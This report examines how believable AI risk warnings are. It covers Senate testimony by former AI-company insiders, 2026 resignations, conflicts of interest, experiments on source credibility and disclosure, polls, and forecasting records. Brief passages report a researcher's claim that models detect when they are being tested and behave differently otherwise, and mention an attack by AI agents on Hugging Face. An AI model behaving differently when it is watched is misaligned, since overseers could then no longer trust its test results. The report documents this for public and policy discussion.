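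Their approach to misuse follows from an example in which someone asks a model to write a persuasive email to a company's staff. The email may be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud, and the model cannot tell which from the request. Making the model safer will therefore not stop the fraud, but email filters and staff training might. For the same reason, they prefer resilience, meaning stronger defences throughout society, to limiting powerful models to a few organisations. They fear that licences would concentrate the industry and leave everyone exposed when one of the few protected models leaked. They also support reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers and research to reduce uncertainty, because these would be useful whoever turns out to be right.

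The argument about slow adoption is strong for hospitals but weak for AI companies, because a laboratory that uses its own model to build the next one does not have to wait for customers, regulators or new buildings. If that process gets very fast, models could become far more capable before the rest of the economy has adapted to the current ones. This depends mainly on whether AI research has hidden bottlenecks, such as the time experiments take. The Hugging Face attack also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that companies will limit their agents' access out of self-interest. But it supports their case for stronger defences, since the next group of agents may belong to someone who does not want to be stopped.

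### Insiders before the Senate in September 2024

Former insiders can report facts that neither professors nor executives are likely to provide. Blumenthal and Hawley invited four of them to testify at the 17 September 2024 hearing, the last of the six that Leach studied. The witnesses were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, formerly on OpenAI's technical staff; Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, quotes Hawley's remark that executives at earlier hearings had "a very significant financial interest in what they're saying".

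Saunders gave the most specific new information. He had worked at OpenAI for three years before resigning in February 2024 (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He told the senators that for long periods, weaknesses in the company's security would have let him or hundreds of other employees steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that the team responsible for controlling future AI had broken up after its leaders and several researchers struggled to get the resources they needed. Blumenthal recalled that Altman had come to his office and assured him that there would be safeguards.

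In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), Toner explained how this can happen even at companies that are trying to be careful. She wrote that companies need billions of dollars from investors and want to release products before their competitors do, but nobody knows how much testing is enough, so launch dates determine how much safety work staff can fit in. Her time on the board, she wrote, had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

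Companies often say that the science of AI safety is too young for regulation. Toner argued that if nobody knows how to make AI systems safe, companies have little basis for telling the public to trust them. Yew and Judge made a similar criticism a year later.

She asked for six things: disclosure by developers, research on measurement and safety, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government and clearer liability. She agreed with Russell about China. She had studied its AI industry and concluded that it was "far from being poised to overtake the United States", but neither her assessment nor his has held up well.

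Saunders left a well-paid job. Toner lost her board seat involuntarily, after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and his staff and investors forced his return, but she continued her work at Georgetown University. Google had dismissed Mitchell more than three years before she testified. Toner and Mitchell therefore had reasons to dislike their former companies, which makes Saunders's testimony more valuable as a check on theirs.

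Other former employees had more to lose financially. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement after journalists revealed it, and he kept the shares. Such agreements help explain why so few insiders speak publicly.

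### Two resignations in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, reached far more people than any Senate witness. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry, writing that the companies were "racing straight to superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million.

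Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Employees there receive their first shares after six months, so he received none. The shares were unusually attractive because Anthropic was preparing to go public that autumn. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might benefit if his warning damaged only Anthropic, but he accused both companies.

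He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he was worried about what pressure would do in future. He thought fear of OpenAI and China sometimes became an excuse for pushing ahead. His main technical claim was that models detect when people are testing them, so a good result may not show how they behave at other times. The second *International AI Safety Report* had already described the same problem.

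Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His reply is strong evidence that employees hold such views sincerely, because he had nothing obvious to gain from embarrassing his employer shortly before its share sale.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before the argument over Coxon's post. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), published on 11 September, he wrote that competition pushes every company to spend too little on safety. He thought that keeping progress at its current pace might be a success in itself. The obstacles he named were politicians' lack of will to restrain AI and the risk that companies agreeing to slow down together would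 break competition law. He asked for more disclosure about AI that improves itself, reports on near misses as well as accidents, and minimum standards for safety frameworks, with independent assessors to check them.

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" the next day. It made closely similar requests, including one for inspectors from organizations such as METR, which Benton was about to join. But one day is very little time to write a long essay and a detailed plan. The two men had worked at the same company and probably drew on the same internal discussions. Coxon's post may have affected when Amodei published the essay and how many people read it.

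The effect on Congress is also uncertain. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind the same legislation. But a bipartisan Senate bill was already close two days after the post, and senators rarely negotiate one that quickly, so work on it had probably begun earlier. Coxon did attract unusual allies. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon would appear at a 15 September event with Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump who had signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence.

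### The limits of independence

Benton's case shows how hard it is to be fully independent. He asked for independent assessments while joining METR, which carries them out and could grow considerably if governments made them compulsory. This is a conflict of interest by the definition applied to executives, though a mild one, since METR is a non-profit and Benton said openly that he was going there. METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access to models and computing credits, which the companies could withdraw.

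Several leading academics have had business interests. Bengio's institute took money from Google, and he co-founded Element AI, which a larger software company bought in 2020. Hinton became wealthy partly through Google. These ties give them more reason to praise AI than to warn about it, so the ties do little to discredit their warnings.

Money from donors who fear AI is a more serious problem for the warnings, because it rewards alarm. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $16 million to Russell's research centre. It was also the founding funder of Toner's centre, and Toner had once worked for the foundation. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research in 2015, eight years before he signed its pause letter. LawZero's first donors included Eric Schmidt's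 philanthropic organization. Because of these ties, warnings from different institutions may not all be independent judgements. The ties do not show that anyone changed an opinion for money, and donors naturally look for people who already agree with them.

Academics also depend on companies for evidence. Russell told the senators in 2023 that his group had spent three years negotiating for data from a large platform, which withdrew at the end. An OECD official told him he was about the tenth person to describe such an experience. Because companies can withdraw access, scientists who have it may be less free to speak than those who rely on what companies publish.

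### Which proposals became law

Scientists and insiders have had some success with their proposals, mainly the cheaper ones.

| Proposal | Who asked for it | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | Amodei, Bengio and Russell, 2023 | Law in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Information about training data | Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023 | Law in the European Union and California |
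| Protection for whistleblowers | Toner and Saunders, 2024 | Law in California, mainly for staff who manage serious risks |
| A kill switch | Russell, 2023 | Vetoed in California in 2024; in a House bill since July 2026 |
| Licences | Bengio and Russell, 2023 | In the MONITOR Act, which has not passed |
| Equal spending on safety and capabilities | Bengio, 2023 | No law |
| A ban on superintelligence | Signatories of the 2025 statement | No law |

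The critics who talk least about extinction have been surprisingly successful in influencing policy. Newsom signed a law on training data the day before he vetoed SB 1047. In 2019, Mitchell and Gebru helped invent the model card, a short document that explains what a model is for and how well it works. SB 53 lets companies use such documents to provide the information it requires about new models. Musicians, publishers and other rights holders also wanted the data laws, so the laws cannot be credited to Gebru and Bender alone.

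California's whistleblower protection is narrower than Toner and Saunders wanted. It would probably have covered Benton, who worked on safety, but perhaps not Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable. Coxon nevertheless saw things that worried him, which suggests that lawmakers protected too few employees.

Scientists sometimes could not get a hearing for their ideas until executives backed them. Gary Marcus proposed a federal agency before Altman did in May 2023, but senators were most impressed that Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. Benton asked for independent checks a day before Amodei did, but Senator Schiff praised Amodei's version. Toner quoted Altman and Amodei on the danger of AI in her testimony, since senators could hardly dismiss fears that the companies' own leaders had expressed.

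This kind of help lasts only as long as the executive wants to give it. Altman asked for licences in 2023 but had turned against them by 2025. Bengio and Russell, who also testified in favour of licences in 2023, had not changed their minds. There is less evidence that executives pushed scientists aside altogether. Two of the three witnesses at the July 2023 hearing were professors, and Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licences six weeks later. The measures that failed would also have faced opposition from investors, trade groups and a Congress that passes few technology laws. But no leading executive adopted Russell's strict recall rule or Bengio's demand for equal spending, and neither idea has come close to a vote in Congress.

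## How self-interest affects whether a warning is believed

Senators took a proposal more seriously once a chief executive backed it. Whether they were right to do so depends on how much listeners should discount a claim when the speaker has a financial interest in it. Psychologists have measured how much listeners discount such claims in practice.

### What a warning is worth as evidence

A warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it is not. If 1,000 new technologies look equally worrying and 100 of them are dangerous, a listener who has heard no warnings should give each one a 10 percent chance of being dangerous.

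Suppose that out of 1,000 technologies, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. A scientist with no financial stake warns about 60 percent of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 10 percent of the safe ones. That makes 60 correct warnings and 90 false alarms, so a warning from this scientist raises the chance that a technology is dangerous from 10 percent to 40 percent (60 in 150).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 technologies, 100 are dangerous. An executive who benefits from attention warns about 60 percent of the dangerous ones, but also about 40 percent of the safe ones. That produces 60 correct warnings and 360 false alarms, so a warning raises the chance that a technology is dangerous from 10 percent to only about 14 percent. The warning would be worthless only if the executive warned about safe and dangerous technologies at the same rate. The executive may be sincere, since people can come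 to believe what suits them.

The same executive can become more believable by backing the warning with a sacrifice, such as delaying the company's best product by a year. Suppose the executive would do this for 30 percent of the dangerous technologies but only 5 percent of the safe ones. With 100 dangerous technologies and 900 safe ones, that gives 30 correct warnings and 45 false alarms, so the chance that a technology is dangerous after such a warning returns to 40 percent.

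| Invented speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Chance of danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist with no stake | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Executive, free warning | 60% | 40% | 14% |
| Executive, costly warning | 30% | 5% | 40% |

A sacrifice makes a warning more believable only if the speaker would be much less willing to make it if the danger were not real. Signing a sentence about extinction requires no sacrifice. Anthropic's six-week delay required some, but a company might also accept a short delay to look responsible. Jacob Coxon's decision to leave his employer before receiving his first shares is harder to explain as advertising.

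Agreement between speakers makes a warning more credible only if they reached their views separately. If two of the invented scientists judge independently, both will warn about 36 of the dangerous technologies and 9 of the safe ones, so two warnings raise the chance of danger to 80 percent. If the second scientist repeats the first, the chance stays at 40 percent. Some research centres share donors, so their warnings may not be independent.

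Outsiders can't easily tell how often an AI executive would raise a false alarm, because alarm may attract investors but may also bring regulation. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that executives in the tobacco and energy industries typically played risks down. An executive with an incentive to do that would rarely warn about a safe product, so a warning from one would be strong evidence of danger. Listeners can rely less on an executive's word when the executive publishes a test that other researchers can repeat.

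### The same article under two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested how far people's beliefs depend on the source. They gave history students at Yale short articles on four disputed topics, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Everyone who read a given version saw the same text, but the source named at the end varied. Some students thought the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of the class considered trustworthy, while others thought it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1 percent trusted.

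The students had stated their opinions five days earlier, in what they believed was an unrelated survey. They stated them again right after reading the articles and four weeks later. Sixty-one students attended all three sessions and read four articles each, which gave 122 readings of articles attributed to trusted sources and 122 of articles attributed to distrusted ones.

| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
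|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly after reading | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Net share of opinions that moved towards the article, straight after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Further change over the next four weeks | −10.7 points | +7.4 points |

The students learned about as much from sources they distrusted as from sources they trusted, but the distrusted sources were much less likely to change their minds. The difference varied by topic. When Oppenheimer was named as the source, a net 36 percent of readers were persuaded, compared with a net zero for Pravda. On the future of cinemas, however, a distrusted gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than Fortune magazine.

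After four weeks the two groups had moved by almost the same amount, roughly 12 and 14 percent. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the source they had rejected. Psychologists call this delayed gain the sleeper effect. Later researchers found it weaker and less reliable than these results suggested. According to the encyclopedia article *Sleeper Effects*, a 2004 research synthesis found that the effect occurs under certain conditions, such as when people think hard about a message as they receive it.

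A senator who dismisses an executive's warning as self-serving might therefore half accept it a month later. But Hovland and Weiss expected no such effect when people can't think of a position without remembering who holds it. That may well be true of warnings from Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, whose names appear in nearly every account of them.

The experiment also didn't include a source who, like an industry leader, knows a great deal and has a great deal to gain. Oppenheimer seemed both better informed and more honest than Pravda, so the results can't show which quality persuaded the students.

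### What happens when advisers admit a conflict of interest

Ian Hogarth told readers of the Financial Times that he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups. Such disclosure lets readers adjust for a possible bias, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that it can leave the audience worse off.

Their main experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same name describes in detail, used 147 students and six jars of coins. Students acting as estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Advisers examined the jar closely and sent the estimators a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about this second arrangement.

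| Average per jar (true average value: $18.16) | Shared interest, disclosed | Conflict, hidden | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

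Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimators knew about the conflict of interest. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may expect estimators to discount the advice and so inflate it to compensate. They may also feel less guilty because the estimators have been warned. After disclosure, estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4.

There is good evidence that disclosure made the advice worse, but weaker evidence that it reduced the estimators' earnings, since that drop narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The task was also flawed because students tended to undervalue the jars, so someone who sensibly marked down inflated advice could end up further from the truth. Cain and colleagues ran a second experiment with 261 people and four real houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers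 who wanted high guesses suggested about $236,000 when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when they had to disclose it.

Later results are mixed. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), a follow-up study, found that disclosure had little or no effect on the people receiving advice, and Sunita Sah found the same when she repeated it in 2019. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) lists three studies in which disclosure improved the advice. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found in six experiments that people may trust advice less after a disclosure yet feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would mean denying the adviser something the adviser openly wants. A legislator might feel some of that pressure after dinner with a friendly chief executive.

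Specific numbers may be especially hard to ignore. Cain's dissertation also reports a test in which 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high or too low. Their answers still shifted toward the suggested figures, and the warnings made no significant difference. If people treat estimates of AI risk the same way, a figure such as Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent could affect listeners who think they have disregarded it.

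These experiments simplify the problem, because an estimator who learns that the adviser wants a high guess knows to guess lower. Hogarth's readers could not tell which way to adjust, since a slower AI race might have raised the value of some of his companies and lowered that of others. Selling shares, as he did after his appointment, helps an audience more than disclosing them, because it removes much of the need to guess how they might influence his warnings.

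### AI experts who read three warnings

Students guessing the value of coins may not behave like specialists reading about their own field. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. He asked them to rate nine statements, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They then each received one of four texts at random and rated the statements again.

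The first text was a summary by Professor Stuart Russell of the problem of controlling AI. The second was Bill Joy's essay from 2000. The third was part of "Situational Awareness", in which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes very rapid progress in the near future. The fourth was a Wired article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as a comparison.

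None of the texts had a statistically significant effect. Opinions moved slightly towards greater concern, and readers found Russell's text the most convincing. Field takes the small changes as a sign that experts hold settled views of AI, either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent.

That may be true, but the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text. About 10 percent of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded, and those with strong opinions may have been the most willing to take part.

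The study also can't show whether self-interest matters, because each author's text was different. Russell's excerpt may have done best because readers respected a professor, because he argued better or because he wrote more calmly. Joy's essay is mostly about other technologies, so it might have changed few minds about AI no matter whose name was on it. The criticisms Field quotes are about the arguments, for example that they extend a trend line into the future, and none mentions the author's money, though he quotes only a selection.

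A better test would copy Hovland and Weiss by giving everyone the same warning and changing only the name and job of its author. Some readers would think it came from the head of an AI company, others from a professor without industry funding or an employee who had just resigned. The researchers would also need to ask about the danger and the proposed remedy separately, because a reader might believe an executive about the danger but distrust the remedy.

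### Whom the American public trusts

Americans were very suspicious of AI executives in the autumn of 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 30 September, soon after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. Three weeks later, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whom people would trust to regulate AI.

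| Pollster | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, not at all 45% |
| Quinnipiac | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| Navigator | Which three of these do you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organization 21%, none of them 17% |

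The table paraphrases the poll questions. Navigator defined independent experts as people outside both the government and the AI industry, which is the closest either poll came to asking about scientists. Navigator also asked about a hypothetical federal agency similar to the one that approves medicines. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported on an AP-NORC poll from early October in which people had little confidence in either party to manage AI.

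Many people share the fear that AI executives state without trusting the executives themselves. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were concerned about human survival and 74 percent had little or no trust in AI leaders, so at least 47 percent must have given both answers. Some of them may have learned about the danger from scientists or from news of the attack on Hugging Face. Distrust could also add to the fear, since a powerful technology is more frightening when people don't trust those who control it.

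The polls don't measure whether people believe executives' warnings. A person may think Altman is untrustworthy in general and still believe him when he says something bad about his own product. The polls are more informative about remedies. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and in Navigator's poll more than twice as many people chose independent experts as chose the companies. An executive who proposes self-regulation will therefore find few supporters, however seriously the public takes the danger.

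### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics worry mainly that people who believe the warnings will overlook other problems. Timnit Gebru has called talk of extinction a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI, and has questioned the credibility of those who praise the technology and then warn about it. The journal Nature argued in a 2023 editorial that such talk lets a small group of executives dominate the debate about regulation.

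Swoboda and colleagues, who are mostly philosophers, set this criticism out as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation;
- it helps companies direct public discussion towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

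The second premise is that these effects draw attention away from the harm AI does now.

Swoboda and colleagues question each step of the argument. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment than warnings are, and that executives dominate policy debates in many industries because they are already rich and powerful. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed several laws on deepfakes and other current problems, and President Biden's order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention is fixed, since concern about one kind of risk can make people more alert to others.

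The reply is convincing against the claim that concern about extinction has crowded out everything else, but less so about particular decisions, such as the British government's closure of two broader advisory bodies while it built up Hogarth's taskforce. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. Removing prejudice from training data, for instance, helps people today but might do little to prevent extinction. They also found limited evidence that companies consistently direct discussion towards the future, a conclusion that became harder to defend after Altman and Amodei published their statements of November 2026. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so he has an interest in the answer.

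The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim on individuals in experiments published in 2025. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their main result, which was that people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about the harm AI already does.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that frightened readers forget about biased software. But as the review notes, it doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A voter can worry about two things at once, but a legislative committee that spends a day on runaway AI can't spend the same day on facial recognition. Critics such as Gebru are mainly concerned with choices of that kind, which an experiment on individual readers can't test.

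### Track record as a separate test

A listener who can't judge a speaker's motives can still check the speaker's earlier predictions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts about AI with 18 months of actual progress. He concluded that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

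| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026 | They reached $100 billion by July |
| Todd: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | It scored 94% by September |
| Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | It seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |
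| Most forecasters: no large effect on GDP or employment yet | Correct |

Todd has an interest in this result too, because he argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. But he also reported his own misses, including a forecast that gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

The company leaders' forecasting record weakens one common reason for ignoring their warnings, which is that they exaggerate what AI will soon be able to do. Their advantage in forecasting is unsurprising, since they see models before the public does and decide how much to spend on the next ones. Their forecasts still erred in the direction that helps a company raise money.

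Executives who have predicted AI progress accurately may still be wrong about its danger, because a disaster depends on more than capability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance of superhuman AI by 2035 and a 10 percent chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 5 percent. If the executives' good record persuades the listener to raise the first figure to 90 percent, the overall risk rises to 9 percent. The second figure stays at 10 percent because accurate predictions of test scores and revenue provide very little evidence about whether people could control such AI.

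Forecasters also get much less practice predicting danger than benchmark scores. Each new model can be tested on a benchmark, so people who predicted the wrong score can find out and adjust. Nobody can learn about extinction this way, and if a lesser disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster may have been wrong or the precautions may have worked.

Eric Schmidt's record shows that judging AI's capabilities well does not guarantee judging its risks well. Todd names him as one of the few people who, in July 2025, foresaw AI's advance in mathematics, a forecast Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy" at the time. Yet in 2016, when an interviewer raised the possibility that AI might wipe out humanity, Schmidt answered, "don't you think humans would then go about turning these computers off?" Swoboda and colleagues note that by 2023 he was describing AI as an existential risk, though mainly because people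 might misuse it.

Dated forecasts about specific harms would be a fairer test. In July 2023, for example, Amodei warned the Senate that AI might help many more people make biological weapons within two to three years. OpenAI's precautions two years later fit his timing, but OpenAI also has a stake in AI, and the precautions show only that a model might provide such help, not how likely anyone is to use it in an attack.
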